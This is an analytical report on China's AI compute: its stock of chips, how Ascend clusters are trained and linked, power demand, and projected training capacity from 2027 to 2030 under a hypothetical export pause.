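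In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in China. The estimate counts chips by location rather than ownership, and it may include smuggled chips that Chinese customs recorded on arrival. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to the 1.16 million H100e gives 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

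A second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates China's compute from demand. It calculates that serving every Chinese chatbot, business customer, recommendation system and surveillance network takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino assumes that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. He adds 128,000 for training, then divides the total of about 558,000 by 20%, his estimate of the share of all purchased chips that are working at any moment. The result is 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's number.

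The match depends on the 20% figure, which Corvino took from conversations and other people's estimates. Using 10% would give 5.6 million H100e, and 30% would give 1.9 million. He also seems to have counted idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. About 271,000 chips are working at an average moment, with 237,000 serving models and about 34,000, averaged over the year, training them. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, so the demand-side estimate cannot rule out a total half as large as the supply-side one.

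An official Chinese figure may be a better check. A reader's comment on Zakaria's article cites a speech, published by China's National Data Administration, that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the precision. The total is 1.6 million H100e if the speech referred to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if it referred to 8-bit.

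All these estimates describe the end of 2025, and China has added a great deal since. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling, the stock inside mainland China at the end of 2026 is roughly as follows:

| Source | End of 2025 (H100e) | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 100,000 | 560,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 240,000 | 900,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 900,000 | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 |
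| Total | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |

Uncertainty about smuggling before 2026 by itself gives the final total a range of 3.1 to 4.4 million. The table leaves out the H200s in Hong Kong, which would raise the central figure to 4.1 million, and does not subtract broken chips.

China's share of the world's compute is probably falling even as its stock grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace it would exceed 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and a Chinese stock of 3.5 million would be about 7% of it, down from about 10% a year earlier. Chinese-designed chips now also make up more of China's stock than foreign chips do. This matters because, according to Corvino, Chinese laboratories need their best chips for training, including foreign ones such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

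### Failures, spare parts and ageing

The estimates count all the chips that China has acquired, whether or not they work. ChinaTalk's estimate does not adjust for chips that have burned out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before they are running, so some of the 1.4 million H100e added in 2026 will not be running until 2027.

Chinese operators do not publish failure rates, so the rates used here are only illustrative. If 5% of chips failed each year, China would lose about 175,000 of its 3.5 million H100e in the first year of a pause. At 10%, it would lose 350,000. New production would more than replace either loss, since Huawei would have made about 500,000 H100e in 2026 even without foreign memory. At that rate of production, China's total would shrink only if more than about 14% of its chips failed every year.

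But new Ascends would not fully replace the foreign chips, which have better software and, in most cases, faster memory. China will have about 1.5 million H100e of foreign chips at the end of 2026. After two years with no imports, 1.3 million would be left if the annual failure rate were 5%, or 1.2 million if it were 10%.

Spare parts could matter more than the failure rate. Nvidia chips usually come eight to a server, and a job that needs all eight stops when one breaks. At a 5% annual failure rate with no repairs, 66% of servers would have eight working chips after one year, and 44% after two. If technicians could move good chips from broken servers into others, about 90% of the chips would be in complete servers after two years. Owners would have to be willing to take servers apart, and competing companies might not want to share chips.

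Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and in a pause it would presumably stop supporting legal ones too. Zakaria considers it unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Some faults cannot be repaired. For example, the memory is inside the chip's package, so when a memory stack fails, the whole chip usually has to be replaced.

The age of the chips is a smaller problem. Data centers normally retire chips when newer ones can do the same work with less electricity, but during a pause Chinese companies could not buy newer foreign chips and would have good reason to keep the old ones running. The oldest large group is the A100s and A800s from 2020 to 2023. If all of them failed, China would lose about 100,000 H100e, less than 3% of its total.

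## Training large models on clusters of Ascend chips

China may hold the equivalent of about 3.5 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2026, but a lab can train a model only on chips that it can connect and keep running together. The chips have to share the work and exchange results at every step, and the training run has to recover when parts fail. Because each Ascend chip is slower than a current Nvidia chip, a Chinese lab needs more of them for the same run, and larger clusters are harder to operate.

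### Sharing the work

A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. The simplest arrangement gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch, but large models do not fit on one chip. The 285 billion parameters of Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom released in late 2026, take up 570 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is more than four times the memory of an Ascend 910C, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate results. The developer therefore has to divide each copy among many chips, which must exchange data repeatedly within each step.

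Utilization is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work on the model. For a language model, the usual estimate is

utilization = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak operations per second)

The 6 stands for two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate the updates. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, so the formula counts only the active parameters. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model has 256 experts in most of its layers and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. About 17 billion parameters are active for each token.

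A cluster would deliver about 34% of its peak computing speed (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9) if slow memory and weak software held its chips to half their peak speed while computing, the chips spent a quarter of each step waiting for data from one another, and breakdowns took up a tenth of the running time. Published utilization figures usually leave out the time lost to breakdowns.

Breakdowns become more frequent as a cluster grows. If 5% of chips fail each year, a cluster of 8,192 loses about one a day and a cluster of 50,000 about seven. Faulty cables and software crashes cause further interruptions. After each one, the operators restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. If each recovery took three hours, one failure a day would waste an eighth of the running time, and seven would waste about 21 hours of every 24. China Telecom cut its recovery time from three hours to minutes, according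 to the Chinese AI news outlet 量子位 (*8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开*, 2026). China Telecom says its cluster was available more than 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for the 16,000 Nvidia chips that trained one of Meta's Llama models.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them in a single fast network. It sells these systems as supernodes or SuperPoDs.

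| System | Chips | Speed of each chip's link, one way (TB/s) | Total H100e | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 0.4 | about 300 | Since 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | about 4,100 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | 1.1 (2025 plan) | about 4,100 | 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | about 180 | Shipping |

The CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks and can do more total arithmetic per second than Nvidia's single-rack NVL72, although its links are less than half as fast. Both systems use non-blocking networks, in which any chip can send data to any other at full speed even when all the chips are sending at once.

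Epoch AI reports that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so the Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects them in layers. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several switches and shares links with other traffic. The 1 terabyte per second in the table is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and data may reach distant chips much more slowly. If the links leaving a group could carry only a quarter of what its chips can send, and all the chips sent data to other groups at once, each would get 0.25 terabytes per second, less than the older CloudMatrix provides. Huawei has not published measurements of how much speed the larger system loses.

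Large Nvidia clusters also have layers of faster and slower connections. When data leaves a 72-chip rack, the bandwidth per chip falls ninefold, to 0.1 terabytes per second. Engineers using either company's hardware have to keep the heaviest traffic within the fast region, which is larger in Huawei's systems. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, but warns that they are difficult to assemble, citing Nvidia's manufacturing trouble with racks of only 72 chips.

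For China Telecom's training run, engineers first used a common method that divides a model's layers among groups of chips working in sequence. Groups often sat idle while they waited for the one before. The engineers then stored one complete copy of the model in each supernode, with the parameters spread over its chips, and sent only the combined updates between supernodes. The chips also fetched the parameters for the next layer while still computing the current one. Dropping the sequential method raised training speed by 16.1%.

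TechNode reports that Ascend 950 supernodes have entered commercial use, alongside more than 1,000 systems built with 910Cs. If the 910C systems have all their chips installed, they together provide as much computing power as about 300,000 H100s. The largest reported training run on Chinese chips used 50,000 chips, about as many as 130 of the 910C systems hold. China could build bigger clusters by combining systems, but their owners would have to give them up and engineers would have to install new links between them.

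The Ascend 960 supernode will match the total speed of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with half as many chips. Huawei designed it to train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026). Its optical connectors are close to the processors, so 5,500 of them replace 40,000 conventional optical modules. Huawei claims that this raises the system's availability to 99.8%. Using fewer chips and connectors should make training easier at the same total speed.

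### CANN and Nvidia's CUDA

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, lets programmers use its chips efficiently, and researchers have written and refined code for it for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. It includes a compiler, a library of standard operations, and HCCL, which manages communication between chips. Most AI researchers write their models in a general framework called PyTorch. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), an adapter matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN routine. If CANN lacks a fast routine for a new operation, the laboratory has to write one or change its model. Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, is a separate codebase that supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

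An Ascend chip has one unit that multiplies matrices and another that does simpler operations on lists of numbers. On the 910C, the matrix unit is strong, but the other unit and the memory are relatively slow. China Telecom therefore compared a model with 60 layers of narrow experts to one with 45 layers of wider experts and a similar number of parameters. The 45-layer model had larger matrices to multiply and fewer of the simpler operations, and it trained about 10% faster.

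Software can make an even larger difference. In a test cited by Epoch AI, changing only the program that served the model raised output on one type of Nvidia system from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Two chips with the same H100e score could therefore differ severalfold in actual output.

Epoch AI thinks the scarcity of Nvidia chips in China could help Huawei's CANN software catch up with Nvidia's CUDA. CUDA improved partly because leading AI companies kept pushing Nvidia's hardware to the limit and reporting problems. Chinese laboratories that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, and many publish their models and methods. Huawei has opened much of CANN's code and designed the 950 to support CUDA's programming style. It has also released the code for pretraining and refining its openPangu-2.0 models, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources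 openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, published the software it uses to serve models on Ascends. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek wanted to help other teams make better use of Chinese chips.

There is some evidence that efforts to improve training on Ascend chips are working. China Telecom says that its first runs on the Ascend 910C reached 60% of the efficiency of Nvidia chips with the same computing power, and that tuning raised this to 93%. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. A pause that cut off foreign chips would remove that choice, and Chinese engineers would have one or two years to improve Huawei's software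 while nearly every large laboratory in the country used it.

### The training record

News reports often say that a company "trained" a model on Chinese chips when it did only part of the work on them. In pretraining, which takes the most computing power, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model to follow instructions or complete tasks, and inference runs it for users. In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips, although Chinese companies widely used those chips for inference.

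| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Parameters (active) | Chips | Utilization | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | All training stages | 718 billion | about 6,000 | 30% | – |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | All training stages and inference | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | about 50,000 | about 7–17%* | about six weeks* |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom, 2026) | All training stages | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 | 93% of Nvidia's efficiency | – |
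| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | Post-training by a team led by Huawei | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Inference | 671 billion | 256 | – | – |

Asterisks mark figures calculated from the developer's statements.

Huawei had trained large models on its own chips before 2026, including *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a dense model, in which every parameter is active for every token. It then trained *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model that it says performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Its engineers simulated different model designs to find one that would run well on Ascends, and reached 30% utilization. These runs showed that large-scale pretraining on Ascends was possible, but unlike other companies, Huawei could call on the people who built the chips and CANN.

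Meituan, a food delivery company, provided much stronger evidence at the end of June 2026, when it released LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware. Meituan did not name the supplier, but *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that it used HCCL, Huawei's communication library, so the chips were almost certainly Ascends. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* states that pretraining covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", and that the team never had to go back to an earlier version of the model to recover from a training problem. In Meituan's own testing, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The scores previously reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were 58.6 and 69.2, respectively.

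*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 chips, cut its daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilization about 1.5-fold, eventually processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day. Meituan gave no absolute figure for utilization, but these numbers are enough to estimate it. With 48 billion active parameters, processing 1 trillion tokens a day requires about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Fifty thousand 910Cs have a combined 16-bit peak of about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, suggesting utilization of about 8%.

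Calculating from accelerator-days gives a similar result without relying on the size of the cluster. If the run took 2 million accelerator-days, the lowest figure consistent with "millions", each accelerator averaged about 58 trillion useful operations a second, or 7% of a 910C's peak. The true figure could be higher, because Meituan may have counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, which would double the estimate, and because the formula omits some of the arithmetic for long texts. But even 17% is little more than half of what Huawei achieved with about 6,000 chips. Estimates of how large a model China could train should not assume that 30% utilization will carry over to clusters of 50,000 or more.

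Meituan finished training despite low utilization. Processing the training text at 1 trillion tokens a day would have taken about five weeks, and 2 million accelerator-days spread across 50,000 chips comes to about 40 days. A laboratory with no other chips could tolerate this inefficiency, especially if a pause gave it a year or more.

China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 910Cs in Huawei's supernodes, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The company claims to have raised training efficiency from 60% to 93% of Nvidia's, but this is hard to assess because it does not specify the comparison. If a similar run on Nvidia chips had 35% utilization, China Telecom's would have had about 33%. The claimed improvement would make training 55% faster. Changes to the training system account for a 15–30% speedup and the model's wider experts for another 10%, which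 together explain a speedup of at most 43%. China Telecom may have made other improvements or measured the two efficiency figures under different conditions.

China Telecom is now training a model with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend chips, and has run into problems it did not see with the 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model predicted text better than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The engineers traced this to small numerical differences between the software that trained the model and the software that ran it, which they had to remove layer by layer. They said that moving away from Nvidia's CUDA platform meant reproducing almost everything themselves, because academic researchers had gained nearly all their experience on it.

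In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chi and Xu (2026) write that ByteDance has pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. According to a November headline from 第一财经, Alibaba's Qwen team was already training its next model on chips from Alibaba's own T-Head. Huawei said in September that developers had trained more than 40 models from the start on Ascend and CANN. Many of these are probably small, and the number alone is weak evidence that the chips can train a frontier model.

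### What DeepSeek plans to do with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience is the main evidence against Ascend as a training platform. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. For V4, which it released in April 2026, DeepSeek used Chinese chips only for inference.

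In June, a team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910C chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, so it had to solve some of the same memory and communication problems as in pretraining. But it started from a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained, and it needed far fewer chips than pretraining would. At the time, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were still struggling with training.

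DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. They would add about 80,000 H100e and take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026, so the installation will probably extend well into 2027.

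Other reports describe plans for training. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority and that Huawei could start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeated a Chinese newspaper's claim that the company would train its next model, V5, on Ascends. These reports are compatible if DeepSeek is buying separate chips for training, and its plans may also have changed since September.

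During a pause, DeepSeek could reassign the Inner Mongolia chips to training, but the network might limit how many could work on one model. Serving users requires fast links only within each group of chips that runs a copy of the model. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), for example, Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. A data center could contain hundreds of such groups connected by slower links. If DeepSeek buys the chips as Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, it will have about 20 systems, each with a network that could support training. Combining them for a single training run would still require fast links between the systems and software to coordinate the work.

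### Electricity

Huawei's approach uses a lot of power because it needs more chips, switches and optical links for the same amount of arithmetic. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Per unit of arithmetic, the Huawei system uses about 2.3 times as much power. The difference could grow, since Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. But Huawei expects the new optical connectors in its Ascend 960 supernode to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip.

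At the CloudMatrix rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Meituan's 50,000 chips would draw about 73 megawatts and DeepSeek's 160,000 about 230 megawatts, not counting the power for cooling the buildings. DeepSeek's site will eventually need power on the scale of a gigawatt, so the Ascend chips are only part of what is planned there.

These loads, though large for one site, are small for China, which generates more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts. If all 3.5 million H100e in the country drew as much power per H100e as a CloudMatrix does, they would use about 6.5 gigawatts, or 0.6% of that average. With cooling, the total would probably still be below 1%. China could therefore power every AI chip it has, along with several years of new production at the 2026 rate.

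Powering a single very large cluster is harder, because the chips need to be close together for the fastest links, so the local grid has to deliver all the power to one site. A site with 500,000 910Cs would draw about 730 megawatts before cooling. An operator that couldn't get that much power at one site could split the training run between several, but the links between them would be slower and utilization would probably fall.

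## How much frontier training China could sustain on its own

A pause would keep the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models, where foreign companies had brought it when the pause began, while Chinese laboratories could continue training. Whether they caught up would depend on how much computing power they could put into one model, how fast they learned to use it better, and how much of their earlier progress had come from copying foreign models.

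### The size of a training run

The total number of operations in a training run is

training operations = number of H100e × peak speed × utilization × time

One H100e has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilization, it does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Huawei could make roughly 120,000 H100e in 2026 with Chinese HBM. In 100 days, that many would do about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and a million would do about 3 × 10²⁷.

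Chips in China probably achieve less than 35% utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for Chinese companies' main training runs on Nvidia H800s. For Ascends, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 30% utilization while the cluster is working and productive work during only 40–75% of the elapsed time, which gives 12–22% overall.

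Meituan's training of LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips fits that range. Cunningham notes that Meituan described the chips as having less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and points to the older, single-die 910B. If the chips were 910Bs, the reported training speed implies about 17% utilization, compared with about 8% for 910Cs.

| H100e | Operations in 100 days at 35% | Operations in 100 days at 17% |
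|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 million | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

A laboratory can also perform more operations by running for longer. A year at 17% gives about as many operations as 180 days at 35%. On the Ascend 950, training with 8-bit numbers would also help, because the chip processes them faster.

### The largest runs so far

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations |
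|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

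The figures for 2026 are Cunningham's. The rest are from Epoch AI, which calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained Kimi K3 on, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as for LongCat-2.0. Epoch AI puts ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵, about the same as Kimi K3. The largest known American training run was about 20 times as large as the largest known Chinese runs.

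American companies have published little about their newest models, so the size of the largest run at the end of 2026 has to be inferred. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the capacity of the largest site to more than double during 2026, to over 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations was therefore possible, but it would have occupied the world's largest data center for up to six months.

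The true figure may be much lower. GPT-5 used less compute than Grok 3, and a forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that the leading American models of late 2025 were sized for only 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. That would be 2–5 × 10²⁶ operations, and reinforcement learning perhaps doubled it. A range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations seems reasonable for a frontier frozen at the start of 2027.

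### What is left after serving users and running experiments

China also needs chips to run models for users. ChinaTalk estimated that this took 237,000 H100e running continuously at the end of 2025, and noted that the world's use of AI, measured in tokens, had been growing about fivefold a year. If use in China grew that fast and chips were busy 55% of the time, serving users would take about 2.2 million H100e by the end of 2026. That is around three-fifths of the 3.5 million in the country, which would leave 1.3 million for everything else.

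Most of the remainder would go to experiments. Laboratories test designs and data on smaller models before committing to a long run, and they also train some models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated from stock market filings that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 23% and 12% of their research computing budgets on the final runs of released models. OpenAI's share was about 10% in 2024. Final runs may account for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

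If 10–23% of the 1.3 million H100e went to final training runs, many companies would be sharing 130,000 to 300,000 H100e, or about 4–9% of China's total. Chinese laboratories seem to have used far less so far. Training Kimi K3 took as much compute as 8,000 H100e could supply in 100 days at 35% utilization. By ChinaTalk's estimate, all training and experiments in China occupied an average of 34,000 H100e in 2025, about 1% of the chips that Chinese companies owned or rented.

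The total number of chips therefore doesn't explain why Chinese training runs have been small. The chips are spread across many companies and cities, the best ones are scarce, and companies also need chips to serve paying users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers. By July 2026 it had reportedly been allocated 16,000 Ascend chips, which Cunningham thinks could handle its current traffic and much of its post-training.

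### Pooling chips in one cluster

The Chinese government could order companies to give up their chips for a single training run. The largest Ascend site with a detailed estimate is in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100e and projects 141,000 in early 2028. At 17% utilization, the present site could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, five times as many as Kimi K3 took. In a year it could do 4.3 × 10²⁶, nearly as many as the largest known training run, Grok 4's. Both figures assume that all the chips there could work on the same model.

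A much larger pool would be difficult to engineer. A quarter of China's 3.5 million H100e is 875,000, which is more than half the capacity of all the Ascends Huawei has made and nearly 11 times Horinger's capacity. That pool would still be smaller than the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e.

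If the pool consisted of 910Cs, it would contain more than a million chips, over 20 times as many as Meituan used. Utilization could easily fall below 17%. Moving the chips and building the network would also take many months. Cunningham warns that developers cannot simply combine chips from different designers in one training run, because their software, networks and number formats differ. However, Cambricon's and Alibaba's chips could run experiments and serve users, leaving the Ascends for training.

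China might do better to pool its Nvidia chips, which its laboratories already prefer for training. If a pool of H800s, H200s and smuggled Blackwells equivalent to 300,000 H100s ran at 25% utilization, it would do 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, the same number as Ascends equivalent to 440,000 H100s. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

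### Training capacity from 2027 to 2030

How these numbers change depends on how many chips China can add. The estimates below start from a pause in January 2027 and cover all Chinese chip designers.

| Year | Chips made from Chinese parts, HBM a year late (H100e) | HBM on schedule (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.7 million | 1.0 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 2029 | 2.2 million | 3.6 million |
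| 2030 | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |

The on-schedule figure for 2028 combines 1.5 million H100e from chips with Chinese HBM and 750,000 H100e from chips with slower memory. The 2027 and 2029 figures are interpolated because Epoch AI gives no output for those years. The 2030 figure is half the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic range of 12–18 million. It is halved in case the Ascend 980 needs twice as much memory as Epoch AI guessed. Reaching it would take about 40,000 wafer starts a month at SMIC, which is within the range of estimates for the company's current capacity. The late column assumes that the supply of HBM is delayed by a year, which looks likely as of the end of 2026.

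The next table shows the total chips in place at the end of each year in three cases. In the first, China has only the chips it makes from its own parts after the pause begins. The second adds the 3.5 million H100e already in the country, of which 5% fail each year. The third adds 280,000 H100e a year from smuggled chips and Ascends made with smuggled memory, about the same as in 2026.

| End of year | Chinese parts only (million H100e) | Plus existing stock | Plus smuggling |
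|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.7–1.0 | 4.0–4.3 | 4.3–4.6 |
| 2028 | 1.9–3.2 | 5.1–6.4 | 5.6–6.9 |
| 2029 | 4.1–6.8 | 7.1–9.8 | 7.9–10.6 |
| 2030 | 7.7–12.8 | 10.6–15.7 | 11.7–16.8 |

The chips China already has would make up most of its compute until late 2028 at the earliest. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s, equal to three million H100e, would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

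Smuggling at the 2026 rate never adds more than about 12% to the total, and it would matter only on a much larger scale. In Epoch AI's implausible case of tenfold HBM smuggling in 2028, Huawei would spend more than $40 billion on the memory and make about 11 million H100e that year. If the projection of 12–18 million H100e for 2030 proved correct, the total in the first case would reach 19–25 million by the end of that year.

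If the government pooled a quarter of the chips for one 100-day run at 17% utilization, the run could be this large:

| End of year | Chinese parts only (10²⁶ operations) | Plus existing stock | Plus smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5–3.6 | 15–16 | 16–17 |
| 2028 | 7–12 | 18–23 | 20–25 |
| 2029 | 15–25 | 26–36 | 29–39 |
| 2030 | 28–46 | 38–57 | 42–61 |

If China combined its existing chips with new ones, by the end of 2027 it could start a 100-day training run about three times as large as Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With new chips alone, it would pass Grok 4's level during 2028. Either way, China couldn't reach 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days before 2030. A year-long run would be 3.65 times as large, so the combined chips could reach that total in a run from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028.

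These upper limits assume that China pools its compute to train a single model, as it might in a national emergency. Without pooling, the largest Chinese runs would probably be closer to Horinger's figure of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 137, and Epoch estimates that it was trained with less than a sixth as much compute. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell at least 2.5-fold a year, and probably faster, because DeepSeek-V3 is a much better model.

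Comparing other pairs of models gives very different rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released six months after Grok 3, slightly outscored it with about a seventieth of the compute. Much of that difference probably came from features that the tested version of Grok 3 lacked, such as long reasoning before an answer. Small models can also learn from larger ones. A threefold improvement each year is a cautious reading of this evidence.

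That would greatly help a country whose compute is fixed. After one year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve as much as a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ does today, and after two years as much as one of 4.5 × 10²⁷. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute used to train the frozen frontier models would need about two years to match them without adding chips.

The main objection is that finding better algorithms takes compute too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says companies run so many experiments before a long training run because they need to be sure the algorithm is right before they spend so much on it. OpenAI's 2024 budget supports this, since about 90% of its research compute went to something other than final training runs.

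A pause would stop most of the world's experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American laboratories with the most compute had about 6 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.74 million. At that growth rate, OpenAI would have passed China's entire present stock of 3.5 million by the middle of 2026. During a pause, Chinese researchers would have a fraction of the compute that produced the earlier progress, and few new foreign results to learn from.

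How much this would slow them is unknown. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments because it knows what has already worked. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Chinese labs might so improve quickly until they had used up others' discoveries, and more slowly after that. If progress were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, closing a tenfold gap in compute would take a little over four years instead of two.

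Even if a Chinese laboratory matched the size of a frontier training run, it could still end up with a weaker model. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its record amount of training data, possibly because xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms.

### Reinforcement learning and AI researchers

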